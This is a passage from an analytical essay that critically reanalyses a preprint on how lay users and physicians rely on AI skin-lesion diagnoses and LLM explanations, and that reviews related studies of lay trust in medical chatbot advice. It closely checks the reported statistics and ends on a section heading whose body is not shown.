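Users' accuracy with LLM explanations did not differ significantly from their accuracy with the prediction alone, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right, the LLM group gained 5.1 points more than the prediction-only group in the adjusted model (p = 0.183), and when the AI was wrong, the LLM group lost 6.2 points more (p = 0.108). Because these estimates have opposite signs, the difference between them is larger than either one and easier to detect. The data therefore support the claim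 that LLM explanations tied users' accuracy more closely to the AI's, but they do not establish separately that the explanations helped more when the AI was right or did more harm when it was wrong.

The second claim is based on few answers. About 78 people were in the LLM condition of the Human-First workflow, and each saw two AI errors, so they gave roughly 156 answers on images the AI got wrong. The 6.5-point difference between LLM explanations and the prediction alone amounts to about 10 of those answers.

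Xu and colleagues also tested heat maps and, separately, similar images against the prediction alone. Neither significantly changed how much accuracy depended on the AI (p = 0.778 and p = 0.367). Testing several explanations raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction, which is common and rather strict, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With three tests, the threshold would be about 0.017, and the LLM result would not meet it. LLM explanations also did not differ significantly from heat maps or similar images in direct comparisons, whether the AI was right or wrong. LLM explanations had the largest estimated effect in both directions, but the results support no further ranking of the four forms.

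The preprint reports a second test of the same idea (p = 0.035), but it adds little evidence because its coefficient doesn't match its description. The text describes the test as comparing how much worse LLM explanations did than the prediction alone when the AI became inaccurate. That difference is 11.3 points, but the coefficient is 4.8 points, with a minus sign in the text and none in the table. The difference on AI-right images alone is also 4.8 points (13.4 minus 8.6), so the test may have measured something other than what the text describes.

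The overall benefit of LLM explanations is also uncertain. The LLM group's average gain was 2.9 points larger than the prediction-only group's, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.102). The break-even points above are uncertain too, since they rely on estimated gains and losses and treat them as exact.

### Poor explanations and good ones

If people were using the explanations to check the AI, bad explanations should have convinced them less than good ones. Xu and colleagues tested this with the dermatologists' ratings of the explanations.

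When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, LLM explanations raised accuracy by about 12 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than similar images. When the explanations were good, the three types did not differ significantly. A poor heat map, perhaps one that highlighted ordinary skin next to the mole, seems to have done little to persuade users, whereas poor text still persuaded them. This did no harm here because the diagnosis was right, but the worry is that users would accept a wrong diagnosis just as readily with an equally poor explanation.

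The preprint reports two different sets of p-values for this finding. Its text gives 0.002 for the comparison with heat maps and 0.011 for the comparison with similar images, while its table gives 0.020 and 0.041. All four are below 0.05, but the table contains eight such comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.006. Only the 0.002 would remain significant, so the strength of the evidence depends on which values are right.

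Zewe goes further, writing that non-experts "found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic". The dermatologists did not rate vagueness, and the significant comparisons are between LLM text and other kinds of explanation, rather than between poor and good LLM text. The claim may come from the regression coefficients, which imply that when the AI was right, poor LLM text produced a gain about 10 points larger than good LLM text did. But neither of the two coefficients used to calculate this figure is significant.

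The difficulty of the images could also explain such a difference, because nobody assigned good and poor explanations to images at random. An image with few visible signs of disease is hard to explain well and hard to diagnose, so users would more often have been wrong about it at first and had more to gain from correct advice. An experimenter could separate the effect of explanation quality from that of image difficulty by writing a good and a poor explanation for the same image and showing them to different people.

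When the AI was wrong, the pattern changed. The only significant difference was among the good explanations, where accuracy fell 12 points further with LLM text than with heat maps (p = 0.033). This difference would not remain significant after correction for eight comparisons either, but it suggests that a good rating from a dermatologist does not make an explanation safe for a lay reader.

In one case that Xu and colleagues present, people followed the AI to the wrong answer when the classifier labelled a dysplastic nevus as melanoma. The mole really was abnormal, so checking GPT-4V's remarks against the photograph would probably have made the wrong diagnosis look more credible. Readers needed to know that a harmless mole can also have an uneven shape, colour and border, and they could not learn that from the text or the photograph.

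In this example the mistake leads to a false alarm, which a doctor who saw the mole could correct. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the classifier had labelled a small, symmetrical, evenly coloured melanoma as a nevus, the explanation could have accurately described its symmetry and even colour, and the reader might not have gone to a doctor.

### Confidence

Seeing the AI's output raised participants' confidence by 1.5 points on average. LLM explanations raised it by 1.9 points, about the same as the prediction alone, while similar images raised it by 1.3 points and heat maps by 0.8.

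On images where the AI was wrong, users' confidence tracked their accuracy less closely with LLM explanations than with the other forms of output (p < 0.001 for the difference between the correlations). Their doubt was therefore a less reliable sign that an answer might be wrong.

Zewe describes the weaker correlation between confidence and accuracy as users being more confident about their wrong answers when an LLM helped them. The correlation could also have weakened because people who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis became less sure of their right answers after reading reasons against them, dropping from 80% to 60% confidence, for example. The two cases call for different remedies, and the average confidence in right and in wrong answers would show which was more common.

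The p-value may also be too low. Fisher's r-to-z test assumes independent observations, and the preprint does not state whether each person's answers were counted as separate observations.

### Who gained most?

Participants who did worst without the AI gained the most from it. Xu and colleagues separated out the "deferential" participants, whose final answers were right only on images where the AI was right. Without AI, these participants were 65.8% accurate, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. With AI, their accuracy rose by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the others, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.083).

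Some people who are bad at judging moles probably know it and rely on the AI, which is sensible given its accuracy. But part of the association between poor judgment and deference follows from how the researchers defined deferential participants, because people who are worse at judging moles are more likely to miss both images the AI got wrong even when they ignore the AI. The LLM condition had the largest share of deferential participants, but it did not differ significantly from any of the other three conditions.

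## Do lay people also over-trust medical advice from chatbots?

The lay participants in Study 1 read a fixed text about a photograph the researchers had chosen, whereas people who consult a chatbot at home describe their own symptoms, ask follow-up questions and can look elsewhere. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on chatbots that advise patients where to seek care, cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Bad advice at that point could keep someone from seeing a doctor.

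Some experiments measure how much people trust a chatbot's answer, and others record what people decide after reading it. People do not always follow advice they trust highly, so the two kinds of result need separate treatment.

### Stated trust in written answers

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 300 lay people to evaluate written answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some for an online health platform, and an LLM had generated the others. Physicians had rated each LLM answer as high or low in accuracy.

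In the preprint *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not reliably tell the LLM's answers from the doctors'. They rated the high-accuracy LLM answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers on most measures, including validity, trustworthiness and completeness. They also rated the low-accuracy LLM answers slightly higher than the doctors', but the difference was not significant. Participants said they were likely to follow the low-accuracy advice, even when it could be harmful or send them to a doctor needlessly.

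This is good evidence that lay readers can find a poor answer as trustworthy as a doctor's. It is weaker evidence that they notice no difference between accurate and inaccurate answers, because only the accurate ones did significantly better than the doctors'. A direct comparison of the two would test this properly. The doctors' answers are also an uncertain standard, since a brief reply on a website may seem less complete than a long one even when it is medically better.

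None of these ratings measures automation bias. Participants had no symptoms of their own, had made no initial diagnosis that they could abandon, and did not have to act on the answers. Someone who says they would follow advice might still call a pharmacist first. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) report a related result in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. In their experiment with 500 people, information about the risks of LLMs lowered participants' trust in LLMs for health information but did not make them more confident about when to rely on one.

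### When good advice gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) let people hold real conversations with a chatbot. The team, mostly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice.

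The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group produced 600 responses. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

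The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. The table compares the models working alone with their conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named a relevant condition in conversation | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

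Participants using the models did much worse. With each of the three models, fewer than 34.5% of their final answers included a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right level of care.

Some of the loss occurred because users did not give the model all the relevant facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user's first message left out important information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

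More accuracy was lost when participants left out relevant conditions that the model had named. Comparing the table with the final answers shows that this happened in about half or more of the conversations in which the model named one. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of these were on the doctors' list. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants chose only slightly better than chance.

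The Oxford experiment looks quite different from the overreliance in Study 1, where everyone saw a single diagnosis. Many Oxford participants never received the right suggestion, or received it along with wrong ones and did not use it. Not using a right suggestion is closer to underreliance, but choosing a wrong one from the same list could be overreliance. The published results do not separate the two, because participants gave no answer before using the chatbot.

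The gap between the models' average of 94.9% on their own and the participants' 34.5% probably overstates how much accuracy was lost in the conversations. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that listed many possibilities had more chances to be right than a participant who listed one or two. The level-of-care results don't have this problem because everyone had to choose a single option. The models averaged 56.3% there on their own, so even participants who always copied them would have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

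The control group was better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means a success rate of about 47% if a third of chatbot users succeeded. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose the level of care, the decision that matters most to a patient's safety. The research group nevertheless claims on its web page for the study that people "are better off using online searches or our own judgment", although Bean and colleagues did not test unaided judgement separately.

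Participants' stated trust again did not match their performance. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends or family for medical purposes, although they had been no better at choosing care and worse at naming conditions.

The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. Newer models might ask better questions or give clearer advice. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether users would do better. Their data give some reason for doubt. When GPT-4o played the patient in place of a human, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. There seem to be no comparable trials of lay users with the models of 2026.

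### How often does wrong advice change a decision?

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, measured overreliance directly in a randomised trial with 600 lay people in Germany. Each participant read a real patient's written description of symptoms and decided whether the case called for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care. They then read a fixed page of advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and decided again.

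Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed about the same with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after). Of the 36 people who were right at first and then read wrong advice from ChatGPT, 14 (39%) gave up their right answer. With Ada, 8 of 29 (28%) did. These samples are small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 25% to 55% for ChatGPT and 15% to 46% for Ada. Some of these people may also have switched to a third option instead of following the advice. Still, the rates are similar to the estimated 30% for lay users who read LLM explanations in Study 1, which suggests that the mole result was not specific to moles.

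The trial's figures for how often people accepted correct advice are unreliable. The article reports that 38 of the 52 people (57%) who started out wrong and received correct advice from ChatGPT moved to the right answer, but 38 out of 52 is 73%. Neither percentage fits the other results. Only 50 people in the ChatGPT group changed their decision, and accuracy fell slightly, so at least as many people must have abandoned the right answer as found it. No more than about 25 can have found it. In the Ada group, the article counts 170 people who started out wrong and received correct advice, but only about 141 started out wrong.

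Of the 50 people who changed their decision after consulting ChatGPT, 39 chose a more urgent option. When self-care was the right choice, the share of people who chose it fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. Following a chatbot's wrong advice may therefore lead to an unnecessary appointment rather than a missed illness. The Oxford participants, by contrast, tended to underestimate how urgent their cases were, whether or not they used an LLM.

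Even if lay people always followed the chatbot, their accuracy on this kind of decision would improve only to a limited extent. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that LLMs chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and lay people in 47.3% to 62.4%. The AI in Study 1 was right more often, so its users had much more to gain from following it.

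Two other experiments show how readily people accept advice, although neither reports how often the advice changed people's answers. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India, who have some training but are not clinicians, followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones in fairly clear-cut cases. They could evidently tell the two apart to some extent. Some of those who followed incorrect answers may already have held the same view.

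Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, had 81 people choose one of three diagnoses for a written case and then listen to a scripted recommendation that gave reasons in two or three sentences. People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the recommendation contradicted it and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But almost nobody has a reason to change an answer when an adviser agrees with it, so the difference does not by itself show any bias. The study shows that a short recommendation can often change people's minds, but not whether they relied on it too much, because the researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct.

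Recommendations that agreed with people's initial answers are perhaps more worrying. They raised people's confidence, and would presumably do so even when the person and the AI were both wrong. An experiment that counts only changed answers would miss this harm, because the person's wrong answer stays the same.

### What a conversation changes

In Study 1, the user and the AI looked at the same photograph, but in a conversation the chatbot receives only what the user types, so users can cause the error that they then accept. Two participants in the Oxford experiment described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in very similar words. The scenario was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Both participants mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the pain had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that participant to seek emergency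 care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second participant had little reason to doubt this advice, because it fitted the symptoms they had reported.

Users can also steer the chatbot towards what they already believe. Several Oxford participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" If the model answers yes, the reply is plausible but does not raise causes the user has not thought of. The user then has the AI's agreement, and in the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, such agreement raised participants' confidence.

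Personal answers may also be more convincing, even though an answer can address every symptom a user mentioned and still be wrong. Kopka, Wang and colleagues also interviewed 24 people while they used ChatGPT or Ada themselves. Those who received generic advice tended to disregard it, while those who felt that the answer dealt with their own situation trusted it more. One participant said that a direct, personal answer was like talking to a real person, which created the trust.

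*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an LLM changed people's answers to questions about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered the questions, discussed five of them with an LLM for up to five minutes each, and could then change their answers. The researchers instructed the LLM to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. When participants found out after each conversation whether they had been correct, a consistently helpful LLM persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful LLM persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

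Medical users are usually in the same position as the participants who got no feedback. Someone who wrongly decides that a mole is harmless may not learn otherwise for months, and someone who recovers from a minor illness may credit advice that made no difference. Jones and colleagues also found that conversations were much more persuasive than static hints. But the hints only named an answer without giving reasons, so the comparison does not show that a conversation persuades people more than a written explanation like those in Study 1.

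Conversation might also reduce automation bias. Users know things about their symptoms that the chatbot does not, and can use them to test its answer. One Oxford participant seems to have deliberately held back information and later used it to check the conditions the model suggested. Another participant's model, Llama 3, at first misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, but the participant redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots also tend to mention several conditions, so users often have no single answer to defer to, though the Oxford participants chose poorly among them.

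The most obvious protection against a wrong answer is to check another source, but users will do this only if they doubt the answer enough. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, people who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, though trust helped when it was right. The users who most need to check another source may therefore be the least likely to do so.

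A chatbot that interviews the user, as a doctor would, could prevent some errors caused by missing facts. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports on one such system in an outpatient primary care clinic. If GPT-4o had asked how quickly the headache came on, both Oxford participants might have received the right advice. But people might also find a wrong diagnosis more credible after a careful interview. An experimenter could test whether conversation raises or lowers automation bias overall by giving some people a wrong diagnosis as fixed text, letting others discuss the same diagnosis with the chatbot, and recording everyone's decision before and after.

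### Lay users and clinicians

No published experiment seems to have given lay users and clinicians the same chatbot output and compared their decisions. Shekar and colleagues came closest by having physicians judge the accuracy of the answers that lay people rated. But those judgments served as the standard for accuracy, and nobody measured whether the wrong answers would have changed the physicians' own decisions.

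Comparing separate experiments does not settle the matter. The lay people who read wrong advice from ChatGPT gave up a right answer 39% of the time, and the physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues did so 35.4% of the time. Both rates are imprecise, and the tasks had little in common. The lay people chose how urgently a patient needed care, while the physicians answered specialist questions with the LLM's sources in front of them.

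## Were physicians in the main experiment really resistant to wrong advice?

Wrong advice hardly changed the accuracy of the primary care physicians (PCPs) in Study 2, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise made them resilient to the AI's errors. That may be true, but the accuracy figures cannot establish it. The task was so difficult for the physicians that they would have gotten few answers right even without wrong advice. They could have followed wrong advice as readily as lay users did, and their accuracy would still have fallen by only two to four percentage points.

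### Accuracy with and without AI

Without AI, the physicians had a top-1 accuracy of 11.5% and a top-3 accuracy of 16.1%. According to the preprint, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 points with AI, to about 33% and 60%. The starting figures are less alarming than they look because the physicians had only a photograph and empty text boxes to work with, and one of the four main diseases was a rare cancer.

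| Form of AI output | Gain in top-1 accuracy | Gain in top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | +25.8 points | +45.0 points |
| Heat map | +21.6 points | +48.8 points |
| Similar images | +21.0 points | +43.8 points |
| LLM explanation | +17.7 points | +36.9 points |

The data do not show which form of output helps physicians most. Zewe writes that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction, and the top-1 estimates fit this. LLM explanations were 8.1 points behind the prediction alone, but the difference is not significant. Its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better, and the preprint gives its p-value as 0.268 in the text and 0.205 in a table. On top-3 accuracy, heat maps had the largest gain.

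The preprint's regression table for top-3 accuracy probably contains a labelling error. It appears to show a significant advantage for LLM explanations (p = 0.037), but the gains above put them 8.1 points behind the prediction alone on top-3 accuracy too. That 8.1-point deficit is in the table, with a p-value of 0.244, in a row labelled as a personality score.

The dermatologists' ratings of the explanations don't help much either. When the AI was right, highly rated LLM texts raised accuracy by an estimated 60 points less than highly rated heat maps did (p < 0.001). That estimate is hard to believe, because physicians gained under 30 points on average on such images. Perhaps very few heat maps in Study 2 were rated highly.

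When the AI was wrong, physicians' top-1 accuracy changed by 0 to 2.1 points, and no change was significant (p = 0.328 to 1.000). Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract that experienced PCPs benefited "irrespective of AI accuracy", but these results show neither a clear benefit nor measurable harm from wrong advice.

The preprint reports a regression coefficient of −34.9 points for wrong advice. This coefficient compares the change in physicians' accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong with the change on cases where it was right, so it mainly reflects how much physicians gained when the AI was right. The accompanying text could easily mislead readers because it describes the coefficient as a drop in performance, but physicians who started at 11.5% cannot have dropped by 34.9 points.

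### The argument for expertise

Orson Xu, the lead author, told Zewe that clinicians start from their own diagnosis and compare the AI's reasons with what they have learned, so they notice a bad explanation. He said non-experts may have no opinion until they read the explanation, and then base one on it. Suppose an LLM justifies a diagnosis of pityriasis rosea by pointing to an oval, scaly patch. A lay reader can see the patch and may accept the diagnosis. A physician knows that ringworm and some forms of eczema also cause scaly patches, so the explanation should persuade her less.

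It is plausible that physicians resisted wrong advice, although their own diagnoses were a poor standard for checking the AI in this experiment. Their first choice was wrong on nearly nine images out of ten. A physician who rejected the AI's advice whenever it disagreed with her would have rejected far more right advice than wrong advice. But she could also use her knowledge to rule out the AI's suggestion without knowing the right diagnosis.

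Physicians also seem to have responded to LLM explanations differently from lay users, whose accuracy became more closely tied to the AI's. With LLM explanations, the gap in physicians' accuracy between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong was 12.8 points smaller than with the prediction alone, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.117). The preprint reports a confidence interval that excludes zero, which is incompatible with that p-value. The standard error implies an interval of about −3 to 29 points for the reduction.

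Most of those 12.8 points come from cases where the AI was right. In those cases, physicians' accuracy rose by 10.0 points less with LLM explanations than with the prediction alone. Where the AI was wrong, physicians did 2.8 points better with LLM explanations. If the pattern is real, it mostly means that physicians followed correct advice less often when it came with an LLM explanation.

### Few right answers to lose

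A floor effect occurs when scores start so close to the bottom of the scale that they have little room to fall. Lay users started at about 70% and lost 21.1 points when an LLM explained a wrong diagnosis. Physicians who started at 11.5% could not have lost that much even if they had copied every wrong answer.

A fairer comparison uses the rate at which people give up right answers after wrong advice. By rough estimate, lay users did this 21% of the time with the prediction alone and 30% of the time with LLM explanations. If physicians did so at the same rates, and were initially right on 11.5% of the cases the AI got wrong, their accuracy on those cases would fall by 2.4 percentage points with the prediction alone and 3.5 with LLM explanations. These losses are only slightly larger than the changes Xu and colleagues observed.

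The experiment was too small to detect such losses. The LLM condition had about 48 answers on cases where the AI was wrong, of which five or six would have been right at the start. If physicians gave up 30% of those, they would lose fewer than two answers, so one physician's change of mind could make the group look either resistant or suggestible. On these cases, the confidence interval for the difference between LLM explanations and the prediction alone runs from −9.3 to 14.9 points, about twice as wide as the largest possible drop in accuracy.

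The results for all four forms together probably rule out complete deference, in which physicians would have lost all 11.5 points. But even this conclusion depends on how often physicians could make the right diagnosis on their own when the AI was wrong. The preprint does not report their unaided accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, and images that mislead a classifier may also be hard for physicians.

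A floor effect can hide good judgment as well as bad. Suppose the photograph shows cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (CTCL), and the AI calls it Lyme disease. A physician notices that the patches are scaly, which is unusual for a Lyme rash, so she rejects the suggestion and writes "psoriasis". She has caught the AI's error, but her answer is still wrong, so her accuracy is the same as that of a colleague who wrote "Lyme disease".

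### How often did physicians adopt the wrong diagnosis?

The three answer boxes gave physicians another way to follow the AI without losing accuracy. In a hypothetical case, the patient has Lyme disease and the AI suggests pityriasis rosea.

| | Entries before AI | Entries after AI | Change in top-1 | Change in top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A | Lyme disease, cellulitis, eczema | Lyme disease, pityriasis rosea, cellulitis | None | None |
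| Physician B | Ringworm, eczema, psoriasis | Pityriasis rosea, ringworm, eczema | None | None |
| Physician C | Lyme disease, cellulitis, eczema | Pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease, cellulitis | Right to wrong | None |

All three physicians adopted the wrong diagnosis to some degree, and B and C made it their first choice. Only C's top-1 accuracy fell, and top-3 accuracy didn't change for any of them. B is the most important case because B's first choice was already wrong before the AI gave its advice, and the physicians in Study 2 were usually wrong at that point too.

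The direct test is to count how often physicians added the AI's wrong diagnosis to their lists, and how often they ranked it first. The preprint does not report these rates, but one figure shows example images on which PCPs followed the AI and gave a wrong answer, so it happened at least sometimes. The physicians typed all their diagnoses, so the team should be able to calculate the rates from its data, which it has promised to share with other researchers.

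The rate at which physicians adopted right advice would provide a standard of comparison. One can estimate it by assuming that wrong advice left average accuracy unchanged and that physicians' unaided accuracy was the same on cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. Under these assumptions, when the AI was right, physicians moved the correct diagnosis into first place about 31% of the time if it hadn't been there before, and added it to their lists about 65% of the time if it had been missing. If wrong diagnoses entered their lists nearly as often, the physicians could not tell good advice from bad, but a much lower rate would give Xu and colleagues good evidence that expertise helps.

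Referrals would be another test without a floor effect, but the preprint does not report whether the AI changed physicians' decisions to refer patients or order biopsies. These decisions matter more to a patient than the wording of the diagnosis. A physician who mistakes CTCL for psoriasis may do no harm if they still refer the patient, but one who accepts the AI's wrong diagnosis of atopic dermatitis and sends the patient home with a cream could delay cancer treatment.

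### Who counts as deferential?

The deferential label covers anyone who got every AI-wrong case wrong, including people who ignored the AI. If *p* is a person's unaided accuracy and *k* is the number of AI-wrong cases, the probability that someone who ignores the AI gets the label is

(1 − *p*)^*k*,

assuming that the cases are independent and equally difficult. With two AI-wrong cases, it is 0.303², or 9%, for a lay user and 0.885², or 78%, for a physician. By this measure, most physicians would look deferential even if they had switched the AI off.

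From the preprint's averages, we can estimate that about 42% of lay users and 83% of physicians met the definition of deferential. Deferential lay users started at 65.8% accuracy and the others at 72.5%, so a 42% share gives the overall average of 69.7%. Among physicians, top-1 accuracy rose by 23.5 points for the deferential group and 11.7 for the others, so an 83% share gives the overall rise of 21.5 points.

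| | Lay users | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share expected to count as deferential if everyone ignored the AI | 9% | 78% |
| Share who did count as deferential (estimated) | 42% | 83% |
| Gap in unaided accuracy expected if everyone ignored the AI | 13 points | 9 points |
| Gap in unaided accuracy in the preprint | 7 points | 19 points |

For lay users, 42% is far more than 9%, so the label seems to reflect a real pattern. Some of these people gave up right answers after wrong advice. Others may have missed both images because the photographs the AI misdiagnosed were also harder for people. For physicians, the label means very little, because the estimated share is close to the share expected if nobody had used the AI.

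The lower half of the table shows that deferential people were less accurate without AI help. Xu and colleagues infer that the users who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. But cases that the AI got wrong and people also missed on their own count towards the deferential label and also lower those people's unaided accuracy.

Suppose all lay users are equally skilled, ignore the AI and give the same answers twice. Those who happen to miss both AI-wrong images and get 69.7% of the other 10 right have an unaided accuracy of 58.1%. Everyone else averages 70.9%. The definition alone would produce a gap of nearly 13 points, larger than the gap Xu and colleagues found. The gap among physicians was larger than the expected 9 points, but its confidence interval (7.9 to 31.0 points) includes 9.

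Less accurate people may still defer more, and they have good reason to if they know their limits. An experimenter could test whether they do, without the circularity, by measuring each person's skill on one set of images and deference on another.

Xu and colleagues also report that the share of deferential physicians was smallest with LLM explanations. However, the differences between the forms of explanation were not significant, and in the adjusted model the share was smaller with heat maps than with LLM explanations.

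### What the medical students add

The comparison between physicians and medical students is the best evidence in the preprint that expertise matters, because both groups did the same task. Physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be classed as deferential (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0, p = 0.037). Participants who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 percentage points less likely to be classed as deferential than those who knew less (p = 0.005).

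Both results use the deferential label, and the regression does not adjust for unaided accuracy. Suppose that physicians can diagnose 11.5% of the AI-wrong cases on their own and students 7.8%. If everyone ignored the AI, 78% of physicians and 85% of students would count as deferential. A difference of less than four points in unaided accuracy would therefore explain the entire result, even if both groups responded to advice the same way. The preprint shows the students' unaided accuracy only in a figure, with no numbers in the text or tables.

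The comparison therefore avoids the objection that physicians and lay people did different tasks, but the problem with the label remains. Xu and colleagues write that LLMs misled students more easily than physicians, but the regression combines all forms of output, so the comparison provides little evidence about LLM explanations in particular.

The preprint's figures do not show physicians' resilience rising steadily with experience, despite the stronger claim in Columbia DBMI's article that it "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Physicians with 10 to 20 years of experience were 16.4 points less likely to count as deferential than those with one to three years (p = 0.024). For those with more than 20 years, the difference was only 3.1 points and not significant.

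The student comparison does support the more modest claim that people who know more about skin disease are more likely to finish with the right answer when the AI is wrong, if only because they are more likely to know it already. That protects patients, whatever the physician thinks of the AI's explanation. It remains unclear whether experienced physicians are also better at recognising bad advice about diseases they cannot diagnose themselves.

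A reanalysis could compare how often students and physicians gave up a right answer, but there were so few right answers that the result would be very imprecise. Counting how often each group adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would work better, because nearly every case in which the AI was wrong could be used. If participants were assigned evenly, the Human-First workflow would have about 190 such cases for physicians and 400 for students. A physician would have started with the right answer in only about 22.

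### Did LLM explanations improve physicians' calibration?

LLM explanations gave physicians the smallest gain in accuracy, but Xu and colleagues say the explanations improved calibration. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494 with LLM explanations and 0.084 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). The researchers suggest that physicians are wary of LLM text and so think harder about the case.

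The p-values imply that the two correlations rest on about 26 and 96 data points. Physicians gave far more answers than that, so each data point is probably one physician's average. In that case, the correlation shows that more accurate physicians were also more confident, but not that they knew which of their own answers were right, which is what a physician needs to know when deciding whether to seek a second opinion.

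A higher correlation between accuracy and confidence across physicians could come from trust in the AI as well as from greater caution. Physicians who followed its mostly correct advice would have become more accurate, and might also have become more confident because the AI agreed with their final answer. Those who ignored it would have stayed inaccurate and unsure.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. With 26 and 96 data points, the test for a difference between the correlations gives a p-value of about 0.05 instead of 0.018. The figure without AI seems to combine physicians from all four conditions, so it does not show how well calibrated the LLM group was before reading any explanations. An LLM group of 26 would be larger than the 19 expected from an even split, but on cases where the AI was wrong, it would still have had only seven or eight correct answers that the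 advice could have changed.

Xu and colleagues report that physicians' calibration was also better with LLM explanations than with the other forms when the AI was wrong (p = 0.010). But each physician saw only two or three such cases and usually got all of them wrong, so the correlation depends mostly on how confident the few physicians who got one right happened to be. The difference was not significant for top-3 accuracy (p = 0.059).

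Confidence rose by a statistically significant 3.5 points with LLM explanations and 2.8 points with heat maps. It also rose by 2.4 points with similar images and 1.8 points with the prediction alone, but these increases were not statistically significant. The effect of LLM explanations did not differ significantly from that of the prediction alone (p = 0.322).

### Right advice that physicians did not use

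The clearest result is that physicians made too little use of good advice. The AI was right on 79.2% of the images they saw. If they had always entered its diagnosis as their first choice, their top-1 accuracy would have been the same, but it was only about 33%.

This result does not depend on any assumption about unaided accuracy. Physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first on at most 42% of the cases where the AI was right (33.0 / 79.2), and reaching 42% would require all their correct answers to have come from those cases. On the other 58% or more, the AI gave them the correct diagnosis and they ranked a different one first.

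The physicians' top-3 accuracy is even more surprising. A physician could have listed the AI's diagnosis by giving up only her third guess, yet top-3 accuracy reached only about 60%. By the same calculation, physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in at least a quarter of the cases where the AI was right.

They may have had good reasons. They were using an unfamiliar system and had no patient history to help them judge its suggestions. They had also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. The classifier's displayed confidence may have been low on many images, since its real balanced accuracy on the four main diseases was only 47.8%. Physicians who treated it as right about half the time would have been close to that figure, but would have underestimated its accuracy on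 the images the researchers had selected.

This caution also makes it unclear whether physicians recognised bad advice, as Zewe implies by writing that clinicians "caught AI errors". Someone who ignores most of an AI's suggestions will also ignore most of its errors. On the estimates above, when physicians started with the wrong diagnosis and the AI offered the right one, they declined to put it first about 69% of the time. If they rejected wrong diagnoses at the same rate, they would look resistant to error even if they could not recognise it.

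## Does expertise protect physicians in other experiments?

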